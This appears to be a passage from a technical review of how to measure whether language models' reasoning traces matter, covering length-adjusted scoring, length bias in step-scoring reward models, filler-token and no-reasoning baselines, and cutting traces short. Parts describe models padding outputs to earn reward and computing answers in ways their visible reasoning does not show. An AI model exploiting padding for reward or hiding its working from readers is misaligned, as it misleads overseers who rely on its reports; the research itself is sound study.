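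To limit this, they added a weak penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and then to length. This reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2%. The attack raised the score by 8.5 points under the penalised regression, compared with 40.8 under a simpler method that averages the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's.

### Length as a mediator of accuracy

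Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator". A better model may write longer answers, and the judge may then reward the length itself. The regression estimates the model's advantage with the effect of length removed, which statisticians call the controlled direct effect. This is the right quantity to measure in chat evaluation if the extra length does not improve the answer.

A program that compares a final answer with the known solution does not give higher scores for length. It marks 408 as correct for 17 × 24 whether the model wrote 50 tokens beforehand or 5,000. Length can affect the score only by changing whether the model reaches the right answer. If training works by making the model compute for longer, holding length fixed removes part of the training's effect.

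Suppose a trained model scores 70% with an average of 8,000 tokens, and the old one scored 60% with 4,000. A regression predicts that the old model would reach 68% if it wrote 8,000 tokens. The gain of ten points then splits into

$$70 - 60 = \underbrace{(70 - 68)}_{\text{2 points at equal length}} + \underbrace{(68 - 60)}_{\text{8 points through length}}$$

After the adjustment, only two points of the ten-point gain remain. The other eight are the estimated benefit of letting the old model write twice as much. Those eight points are not a scoring error, because someone who switches to the trained model does get ten more right answers per hundred questions. The old model had not already achieved them either, since it did not write 8,000 tokens. Training may have taught it to keep working productively for that long.

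The eight points don't prove useful computation either, because they rest on a prediction of how the old model would score at 8,000 tokens rather than on graded outputs of that length.

The split also depends on the length at which we compare the models. If the trained model would score 59% at 4,000 tokens, it is one point worse than the old model at that length, and length accounts for eleven points of the gain instead of eight. Both calculations are valid, but they differ because the trained model makes better use of the additional tokens, which no single "length-controlled" score can show.

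#### Why the prediction is unreliable

The 68% figure was a simplifying assumption. With real traces, the regression might well predict that the old model gets worse at 8,000 tokens, because its longest traces tend to come from hard questions and from attempts that started badly. If the prediction were 55%, the adjusted gain would be 15 points, larger than the observed gain. This is the same error as in the truncation attack, because the regression treats length as the cause of poor results when attempts that were going badly became longer.

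A lack of benefit from more tokens may also be real. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares policies trained with the same setup except for the method of length control. In some settings, the accuracy of individual answers levelled off or fell as outputs became longer, while the policy's most common answer to each question kept getting more accurate. The estimated effect of length can therefore depend on whether the experimenter grades individual answers or the most common one.

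In some training runs, length may not be a mediator. *Logic-RL* (2025) compares a model that became more accurate while its responses got slightly shorter with another whose responses kept getting longer without improving. The paper concludes that changes in length are probably a by-product of training. Two runs cannot establish that in general, but the first clearly shows that accuracy can rise without longer responses.

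### Regressions on accuracy

Few papers from 2025 or 2026 use a length-controlled regression to compare the reasoning accuracy of different models. Feng and colleagues fitted correctness against length, but they did so separately for each model to see how the two were related, not to adjust the models' scores.

The closest case concerns models that answer questions about images. Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, tested models made by their own company, DatologyAI. At each of three sizes they trained a pair of models in the same way, one on data the company had curated and one on the original dataset. They then fitted

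$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = b_0 + c \cdot \text{curated} + s(\text{tokens}) + \text{benchmark} + \text{size}$$

where *s* is a smooth curve relating length to accuracy, and *c* captures the advantage of the curated data at equal length. Over about a million answers, that advantage was 17.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.3 to 21.8.

The unadjusted advantage was 17.1 points, so the adjustment made almost no difference. The models averaged about 39 and 62 tokens per answer, a range in which length had little relation to accuracy. The regression is good evidence that the curated models did not win by writing short answers, but we can infer little from it about models that gain accuracy by reasoning for thousands of tokens. The regression also controls for the benchmark but not the individual question, so differences in difficulty within a benchmark can still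 distort the curve.

Leavitt and colleagues also compared their models with other developers' models. At equal length, their model with about 2 billion parameters was an estimated 7 points less accurate than Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 3.5 points in ordinary use. They call the adjusted figure "a controlled counterfactual, not a deployment number".

The comparison with Qwen3.5-4B, a reasoning model, was dropped because its median answer was 626 tokens long, while the median for the paper's own model was 3. Only 2.2% of Qwen's answers fell within the range that covers the middle 80% of the other model's answers. With so little overlap, the regression has to extrapolate each model's performance to lengths it almost never uses. The same problem can arise when comparing a reasoning model with the version from before its training. A second weakness is that the regression uses one length curve for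 both models, which assumes that extra tokens help them equally.

#### Automatic scores that do depend on length

Automatic scores that check more than a final answer can be biased by length. Leavitt and colleagues first scored image captions with a program that counted how many of a caption's content words also appeared in human captions of the same image. Qwen3.5-4B came last of 14 models, with 31%, partly because its captions were full of words about its own reasoning, such as "identify" and "analysis". When Claude Haiku 4.5 instead extracted the factual claims and checked each one against the human captions, Qwen3.5-4B came first, with 88%. Here, measuring something else was a better remedy than adjusting the first score for length.

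A rubric lists the points a good answer should contain, so scoring with one can favour long answers, which have more chances to include each point. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to medical cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and both models' scores rose with length.

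Part of that rise may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more complete. Wang and Reid point out that prompting a model to write more also changes what it writes. The clinical researchers used the results to adjust the scores of ten models, but they present the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity analysis because they measured the effect of length in just two of them.

### Judges that score reasoning steps

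The AlpacaEval approach applies best where a learned judge scores the reasoning itself. One such judge is a process reward model, a language model trained to rate each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. Developers use it to choose the best of several solutions or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. If its ratings favour long steps, a model trained on them can earn reward by padding its steps.

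Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in *CoLD* by lengthening steps, either by duplicating them or by having a DeepSeek model reword them at greater length. They then scored the original and longer versions with the same judge, and the longer versions consistently received higher scores. When they checked 300 of the reworded steps by hand, 95.3% had kept their meaning. Because the length changes but the content doesn't, this is stronger evidence of bias than a correlation between length and score.

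Their correction has three parts. The first, a length penalty, subtracts a small amount for every token in the step. The second is a bias estimator, a separate small model that learns to detect length and wordy style. The researchers add random noise to its input so that it cannot easily use the meaning of the step. The corrected score of a step *x* is

$$r^*(x) = r(x)\,\sigma(b(\tilde{x})) - c\,\sigma(b(\tilde{x})) - \alpha\,\ell(x)$$

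where *r* is the judge's own score between 0 and 1, σ(*b*) is the bias estimator's output converted to the same range, and x̃ is the step with noise added. The length of the step is ℓ, while *c* and α set the strength of the two corrections. The first two terms equal (*r* − *c*)σ(*b*). With *c* at 1.1, a value that generally worked well, *r* − *c* is always negative, so the more bias the estimator detects, the lower the corrected score.

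In the third part, Zheng and colleagues train the judge and the bias estimator together to predict whether steps are correct. They add two terms to the loss, one that discourages correlation between the judge's score and length, and one that encourages correlation between the estimator's output and length. The aim is for the estimator to capture the effect of length, so that the judge's score mainly reflects correctness.

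They tested the result by having the judge pick one of 16 solutions to each MATH-500 problem:

| Model that wrote the solutions | Accuracy with the ordinary judge | Accuracy with CoLD | Change in length of chosen solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8% | 49.2% | −44% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 37.0% | 37.2% | −32% |
| MuggleMath-13B | 30.4% | 31.4% | −25% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 85.2% | 90.4% | −28% |
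| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.6% | 91.6% | −32% |

CoLD chose shorter solutions every time, but its accuracy gains ranged from 0.2 to 5.2 points. The length penalty alone did not improve accuracy on Llama's MATH-500 solutions. When α, which sets the strength of the penalty, was a thousand times its best value, the full method's accuracy on those solutions fell to 38.8%, below that of the uncorrected judge.

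The main test set exaggerates the problem that CoLD solves. For each question, only eight of the 16 solutions were originals, and the other eight were versions the researchers had lengthened. Some of the reduction in length comes from avoiding these lengthened versions, which an ordinary set of samples would not contain. Zheng and colleagues also used a corrected judge as the reward when training a small Qwen model with GRPO. This model was more accurate and wrote less than one trained with the uncorrected judge, which suggests that the bias can affect what a policy learns.

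#### When longer steps really are better

Training a judge's scores to have no correlation with length can remove valid differences in score along with the bias. A judge is biased if it scores two equally correct steps differently because one is longer. But if longer steps are more often correct, an accurate judge will give them higher scores on average.

Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, found signs of this in PRM800K, a large collection of human ratings of mathematical steps that Zheng and colleagues also used for training. They fitted a regression to about 595,000 steps, controlling for the type of step, its position and the difficulty of the problem. The coefficient on the logarithm of step length was 0.46 for the human ratings but only 0.03 for ratings by GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini underrated long steps relative to the human raters, so a length penalty would have made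 its ratings worse. The human coefficient may be somewhat too high because the researchers counted "neutral" steps as unsound, and some of those may just be short remarks that do not advance the solution.

An experimenter should compare a judge's ratings with experts' ratings at each step length before correcting the judge. Murugaboopathy and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how its ratings differed from experts' ratings, for example that it was too strict overall, especially on calculations. After one round of regrading, the gap between the share of steps it rated sound and the experts' share fell from 7.8 to 0.9 percentage points.

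Correcting for length also doesn't fix a judge's other errors. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that process reward models often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. It attributes this partly to their training data, where correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones even in solutions with wrong final answers.

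## Comparing with no reasoning, and with filler of equal length

A regression can only predict how a model would score with fewer tokens. An experimenter can find out by taking the tokens away. In the no-reasoning baseline, the model has to answer at once, and its score shows how much accuracy needs no visible tokens. In the filler baseline, the model gets as many tokens as its trace had, but they are dots or numbers without content. The gain from reasoning then splits into two parts:

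$$A_{\text{trace}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{filler}} - A_{\text{none}}) + (A_{\text{trace}} - A_{\text{filler}})$$

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems when it answers immediately, 48% after a row of dots as long as its usual reasoning trace, and 85% after its own reasoning. Extra tokens alone are enough for 8 points of the 45-point gain, and the other 37 come from something the dots don't provide.

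### Requested and forced answers

Many models reason even when asked for a direct answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) looked at 20 published comparisons between reasoning and direct answers and found that in 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning when it was meant to answer directly.

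They then measured how much this matters, using 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters. For the requested baseline, they told each model to give only the final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let it generate at most 16 more tokens. Each model also answered the same questions with step-by-step reasoning.

On average, 43% of the requested answers on GSM8K and MATH-500 ran past 16 tokens, as did 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Some of these long answers only restated the question, but a judge model found at least one step of reasoning in 68% of those on MATH-500. Even when a stricter prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", the models still answered at length a third of the time.

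On MATH-500, the long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for answers with full reasoning. A requested baseline can therefore already include much of the benefit the experimenter is trying to measure.

The effect was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over the model's requested answers, but by 16.0 points over its forced ones. The requested answers were long 79% of the time. If the long answers had the full benefit of reasoning and the short ones had none, the measured gain would be 21% of 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 observed.

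The choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most, because some models reason unasked much more than others. Switching baselines reversed the order of 20% of model pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing the prompt template while keeping the baseline reversed only 4% to 8%. The common claim that reasoning helps larger models more held on MATH-500 in seven of eight model series under the requested baseline, but in only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series under the requested baseline and eight under the forced one.

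The forced baseline is better for judging whether a trace is useful, because it leaves almost no room for written reasoning. It also hardly depends on wording, with average accuracy staying between 22.8% and 25.1% across six versions of the request. But starting a model's reply and cutting it short can itself change how the model answers, so a forced score may be lower than what the model could do without reasoning. Forced scores are also harder to get from some of the newest models, which no longer let users switch reasoning off.

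Memorised questions cause a different error. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could answer 80–90% of problems from several well-known competition datasets without reasoning, and its success rate was unrelated to their difficulty. The model had probably seen the problems in training. A high score without reasoning on such problems is weak evidence about whether the model needs its trace for problems it has not seen, so the test requires new questions.

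### How long a task models can do at once

Models have quickly become more capable without visible reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (CoT is chain of thought), Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. They prevented reasoning through prompts and restrictions on the output format, and related each model's success rate to how long people need for the same questions. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

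GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had a horizon of about three minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). Some of the human times were measured, but Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the others. Some questions also test factual recall, so the horizon does not measure reasoning alone.

Ward and colleagues also used a second scale, more directly related to trace length. They had o3-mini, an older reasoning model, attempt each question eight times and recorded the length of its shortest successful trace. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 reached 50% on questions for which that trace was about 1,500 tokens long. One model can therefore do without working that another needs, so experimenters have to measure the no-reasoning baseline separately for every model, including the versions before and after training.

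The trend then jumped. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly every task in the set. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes, based only on mathematics.

An informal test, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, gives a rough idea of how much a model can do without reasoning tokens. One question required the model to recall the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time without reasoning tokens, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade as the last capital city down the Danube, and to 20% when it also described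 the Danube as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city. The samples were small, at 20 to 50 per question, but the questions were newly written, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

The post suggests that Astra's design may be responsible for the improvement. Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to the model's greater general intelligence.

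### Early tests of filler

The no-reasoning baseline shows how much a trace helps but not why. Filler tests whether the extra computation is enough by itself.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning with rows of dots. On eight multiple-choice tasks, they varied the length of the dots in steps of five tokens, from zero to the length of the longest of 100 sampled reasoning traces. The dots did not improve accuracy on any task and slightly reduced it on two. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, also found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

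The result from Lanham and colleagues is most informative for AQuA, a set of algebra problems on which written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the other seven tasks, reasoning added less than five percentage points or lowered accuracy, so there was little gain for filler to reproduce.

A year later, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* showed that a language model can learn to use filler. The task was 3SUM, in which the model receives a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

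The researchers trained small four-layer models from scratch. On lists of 12 strings, a model given filler reached 100% accuracy, while a model without filler reached 66%, about the same as guessing, despite training for five times as many steps.

The model needed special training data to learn to use filler. Half of its training examples showed written solutions that added up every pair of strings in a fixed order. When the researchers trained on filler alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. When they used written solutions in which each step depended on the result of an earlier one, the model failed to learn to use filler in eight of nine runs.

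Filler dots let the network do more work in parallel, but they don't allow an unlimited chain of dependent steps. The network can use each dot's position to add up one pair, with all the sums done in parallel, and a later layer can look for a third string that matches. But the next token is a dot whatever the network has computed, so an intermediate result can't be fed back in as text. Every position also has the same fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another.

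Written reasoning does allow such a chain. In theory, a transformer (the type of neural network these models use) that writes out enough reasoning can solve problems that it couldn't solve with any practical amount of filler, such as working out whether two points in an arbitrarily large network are connected.

### Gains without special training

Recent large models can use filler even though nobody trained them to. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested questions that chain several facts together, such as finding the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Adding a count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on three-step questions and from 46% to 60% on two-step ones. Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-step questions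 but only from 5% to 7% on three-step ones.

The Gemini figures are less certain because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt instead wrote the start of each reply for the model and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it.

The same problem could explain an odd result in Greenblatt's earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on competition problems but lowered it on generated arithmetic, from 53.2% to 31.8%. If filler made the model reason more often, more of its answers would have counted as wrong.

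The improvement Greenblatt found probably came from the filler itself, even though he also told models in the prompt that the filler would give them extra space to process the problem. With both the filler and this announcement, Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% on competition problems. It scored 45.8% when the prompt announced the filler but left it out, and 50.4% when the prompt included the filler without announcing it. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting.

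Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found gains in two open-weight models, neither of which had reinforcement learning for written reasoning:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
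| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Because these models' weights are public, Brauer and colleagues could also examine the network's internal state at each filler dot. They converted each state into the token it most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, usually both facts appeared but the sum did not.

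To check that the model used this information, the researchers copied the stored states at the dots from one question into another. In 13% of cases with 100 dots, the model then gave the answer to the question the states had come from. Many other answers shifted toward that answer without switching completely. The states at the dots therefore hold some of the working.

### Filler added to a worked solution

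Wang and Reid had a Qwen model rewrite correct GSM8K solutions at four lengths, averaging from 19 to 285 words. They removed the final step from each solution and gave the rest to six models. In the filler condition, the models got the shortest solution plus fluent text that contained no reasoning.

The padded solutions were about as accurate as the short ones, with differences between −2.5 and +4.9 percentage points. Wang and Reid describe the filler as matching the longest solutions in length, but the padded solutions averaged only about 119 words, so the fair comparison is with the third length, at about 139 words. Those solutions were more accurate than the padded ones for every model, by 2.1 to 24.7 points.

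At nearly equal length, text that explains the solution helped more than text that does not. But the short solution already contained most of the working, and it had raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points compared with giving models nothing. The experiment shows that padding a good solution adds little, but it does not test whether filler helps a model that has no solution to read, which Greenblatt measured, as did Brauer and colleagues. The models also read text they had not written, so they may have used it less well than their own.

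### Why the results differ

The difference comes partly from the models. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7%, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Haiku 3 showed no significant change, which fits the negative results from 2023. GPT-5.1 did not improve either, so newer models do not always benefit.

The task matters at least as much. With filler, DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on chains of equations but only 1.3 on Greenblatt's arithmetic, and the smaller gain could be chance. The prompts also differed, so the task may not explain the whole gap, but these results are still a reason not to treat the ability to use filler as a fixed property of a model.

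The kind of filler matters less, as long as it is regular. For DeepSeek V3, dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well when the task was to add a number to a fact, while scrambled sequences scored about 10 points lower. The filler's position matters more. Filler before the question gave no gain on any task Brauer and colleagues tried, as expected, because these models process each part of a text using only what comes before it and so cannot work on a question that comes later.

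Too much filler can also reduce the benefit. On competition problems, Opus 4's score rose from 37.0% to 44.0% when it counted to 300, but fell back to 40.6% when it counted to 3,000. A reasoning trace may be many thousands of tokens long, so a test with filler of equal length could miss a gain that shorter filler would show. An experimenter should test several lengths, including the length of the trace.

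### What the outcomes support

If a model is equally accurate with and without visible reasoning, the reasoning has no average benefit on those questions. It may still correct some answers and make others wrong, so the experimenter should compare the results question by question. In tests by Lanham and colleagues, reasoning lowered accuracy from 71% to 66% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task. An average effect near zero could combine such losses with real gains.

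If reasoning helps and filler of equal length does not, the number of tokens alone cannot explain the gain. The simplest explanation is that the model needs the content of its trace. However, the model might instead rely on computation that the trace doesn't show, and be able to do it while writing ordinary sentences but not while writing dots, perhaps because long rows of dots are unlike its training text. If several other kinds of filler also fail to help, this becomes less likely but remains possible. The result also doesn't show that the model needs the whole trace, since it would be the same if the first 300 tokens produced all of the gain and the next 2,000 were repetition.

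If filler helps, the model can use extra tokens to improve its accuracy without writing anything meaningful. Removing the written trace can still lower accuracy, so this result doesn't show that the trace was padding. Suppose accuracy is 40% without reasoning and 85% with either the trace or filler dots of equal length. Removing the trace would lower accuracy by 45 points, while replacing it with dots would leave accuracy unchanged.

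Filler usually recovers only part of the gain from reasoning, and the model may compute the answer differently. When DeepSeek V3 solved chains of equations with dots as filler, Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as when it answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When it wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. They compared the two patterns only by eye and on one task. Still, a model's success with filler isn't evidence that it makes no use of the steps when it writes them out.

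Both kinds of benefit can also occur in one trace. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) found that reasoning helps models recall even simple facts, partly through hidden computation while they generate tokens and partly because they write down related facts that make the answer easier to retrieve. The 8 points that dots add in the example at the start of this section therefore don't show how much of the trace is dispensable, which the experimenter can measure only by cutting the trace itself.

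## Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer

An experimenter can measure how much of a reasoning trace is dispensable by stopping the model partway through and forcing it to answer. If the model is right after a quarter of its trace, it did not need the other three quarters to reach that answer. Everything before the cut is the model's own text, so the test disturbs the model less than filler does. It also takes fairly little compute, because one stored trace can be cut at dozens of points. But several common mistakes distort the result, and most make reasoning look more redundant than it is.

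### The procedure

Lanham and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 as "early answering". For a current reasoning model, the steps are:

1. Let the model reason and answer normally, and store the trace.
2. Split the trace into *N* steps, for instance at the end of each sentence.
3. Keep the first *k* steps and discard the rest.
4. Add the marker with which the model normally ends its reasoning, and then the opening of an answer, such as "The final answer is".
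5. Let the model complete the answer, and grade it.
6. Repeat this for every *k* from 0 to *N*.

The critical prefix is the shortest opening part of the trace from which the forced answer is correct. Its length in steps is

$$k^* = \min\{k : \hat{a}_k = a^*\}$$

where *â*_k is the forced answer after *k* steps and *a*\* is the correct answer. The redundancy ratio is the share of a correct trace that lies after its critical prefix:

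$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

If a trace has 20 steps and the forced answer is first right after step 4, the ratio is 80%.

Lanham and colleagues instead checked whether the forced answer matched the answer after the complete trace, regardless of whether either was correct. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems of AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Changing the answer did not always make it more accurate. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, ranked second to AQuA in how much answers depended on the reasoning, yet reasoning raised accuracy on it by only about one percentage point.

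### Redundancy in four reasoning models

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai and colleagues measured critical prefixes for the same four models they used in their analysis of length. They added 60 GSM8K problems to the 150 from MATH-500, and kept the 1,880 of 2,520 traces that ended in a correct answer.

A program split each trace into steps at paragraph breaks and before sentences that began with words such as "So" or "Wait", and merged any step shorter than 12 words with the one before. The researchers cut the trace off after each step and had the model write its most likely answer (temperature zero) in at most 64 tokens. For traces of more than 30 steps, they tested only about 30 evenly spaced cuts. They also gave the same partial traces to GPT-4o mini, a model without reasoning training, to see what a model that hadn't written the reasoning could recover from it.

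| Model | Benchmark | Mean steps per trace | Redundancy, model's own answers | Redundancy, GPT-4o mini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
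| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

The models' own redundancy ran from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight rows, the median critical prefix was a single step. (The paper also gives a figure of about 76% for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, in a check on how it split the traces, without explaining the difference from 69.0%.)

Redundancy fell from the easiest to the hardest of the five MATH-500 levels, from 71.5% to 58.9% for DeepSeek-R1, from 94.7% to 84.7% for QwQ, from 73.1% to 46.1% for R1-Distill-7B and from 93.9% to 82.6% for Qwen3. The hard problems needed much more reasoning than these drops suggest. Qwen3's mean critical prefix grew from 1.0 step at the easiest level to 30.5 at the hardest.

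For Qwen3, the gap between the model's own answers and GPT-4o mini's was 57 points on GSM8K and 60 on MATH-500. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from its own style of writing. Another explanation is that Qwen3 could answer many of the questions without the trace. The researchers told GPT-4o mini to rely only on the reasoning provided, but Qwen3 was free to answer from the question itself.

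### When models commit to an answer

Other studies from 2026 look for the point where a model's answer stops changing, whether or not it is right. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer before any reasoning and after every sentence of it, then found where the answer last changed. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

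The average combines very different tasks. If we ignore changes that lasted only a few steps, the answer changed in about 1% of queries where Qwen3-4B had to choose a software tool, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 77% of math problems with numeric answers. But the last change often came early. On three much harder benchmarks, including AIME 2026, the models wrote between 32% and 67% of their reasoning tokens after the last change.

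Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the model's confidence instead, meaning the probability it gives its preferred answer. If *p*_i is the confidence after sentence *i*, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Every trace has a largest rise, so this definition would produce a boundary even if confidence grew evenly. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, however, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests that confidence did jump suddenly.

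The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model. It came after 13–23% of the tokens for Google's Gemma 4 and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Some of the text before the boundary was revision. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b traces that switched from a different confident answer averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the boundary mattered by altering some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered 20% of the numbers there, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. The later text mattered less, but altering half of its numbers still changed 28% of the answers. The researchers also warn that this text may serve purposes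 that forcing an answer cannot reveal, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

Models do not always commit to an answer early. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) took GSM8K solutions written by two small Qwen 2.5 models, from a series that predates Qwen's reasoning models, and cut them off after each step. The answer was almost never available early, and accuracy rose gradually. A model can also commit early to a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined image questions that a model had answered incorrectly. Before any reasoning, the correct option was slightly ahead on average, but after a quarter of the trace the wrong option was ahead and stayed there until the end.

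### Lucky hits

The critical prefix is the earliest success in a series of attempts, so luck can make it too short. Suppose a trace has 30 steps and only the last one settles the answer. At every earlier cut, the forced answer is right 30% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one right answer within the first five prefixes is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

On average, the first right answer would come after 3.3 steps, giving a redundancy ratio of 89%, close to the figures for QwQ and Qwen3. But stopping at any fixed point before the last step would reduce accuracy from 100% to 30%.

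Real forced answers are not independent, because neighbouring prefixes share most of their text, so lucky hits are less frequent than in the example. The bias still grows with the number of cuts, so it can make a model with long traces look more redundant than one with short traces.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the answer at each cut repeatable, but adding one more sentence can still change it. Datta and colleagues recorded the most probable answer after each sentence, and on numeric problems Qwen3-4B's answer changed about seven times per trace. That fell to 1.6 when they counted a change only if the new answer lasted several steps. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) found that stopping the model as soon as it was confident at a single step often cut it off while its recent answers were still fluctuating.

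A better measurement samples several answers at each cut. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) provides a practical design, in which the researchers stored one long trace per question, cut it at many points and sampled answers at temperature 0.6. If *A*_k is the share of correct answers at cut *k*, we can define a stable critical prefix as

$$k_{\text{stable}} = \min\{k : A_j \ge 0.9\,A_N \text{ for every } j \ge k\}$$

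This requires accuracy to reach 90% of its full-trace level and stay there. In the example, the stable critical prefix is all 30 steps, so the redundancy ratio is zero.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes an available answer from a stable one, which must be correct at every later cut. That rule can be too strict for long traces. If each forced answer has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that 30 in a row are right is 21%, assuming independence. Sampling and using a threshold below 100% allow for an occasional error.

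Even with sampling, the experimenter is still choosing the cut that looked best, so it is safer to choose it with one set of samples and measure its accuracy with a new set.

### Answers that need no steps

Zhai and colleagues use a definition in which *k* starts at 1, and they report no accuracy for zero steps. A critical prefix of one step could therefore mean either that the first step contained the decisive idea or that the model needed no trace.

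One of their examples shows the difficulty. The problem says that the domain of log *x*² is *x* < *a* or *x* > *b*, and asks for *a* + *b*. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps, and one was enough for the right answer, 0. The model had already worked out the domain in that step. But because *x*² is the same for *x* and −*x*, a model could plausibly give the answer from the question alone.

A model can also answer correctly early on because it has memorised the question, as GSM8K and the problems in MATH-500 have been public since 2021. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) compared a model's accuracy on questions that had leaked into its training data with its accuracy on questions that had not. The gap in favour of the leaked questions grew as the model received less of the reasoning trace.

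A zero-step run, the no-reasoning baseline of the previous section, shows how much the trace adds. If *A*₀ is the accuracy without reasoning, the share of the gain that the first *k* steps deliver is

$$g_k = \frac{A_k - A_0}{A_N - A_0}$$

Suppose accuracy is 60% with no reasoning steps, 75% after five and 90% after the full trace. The first five steps reach 83% of the final accuracy but give only half of the gain from reasoning.

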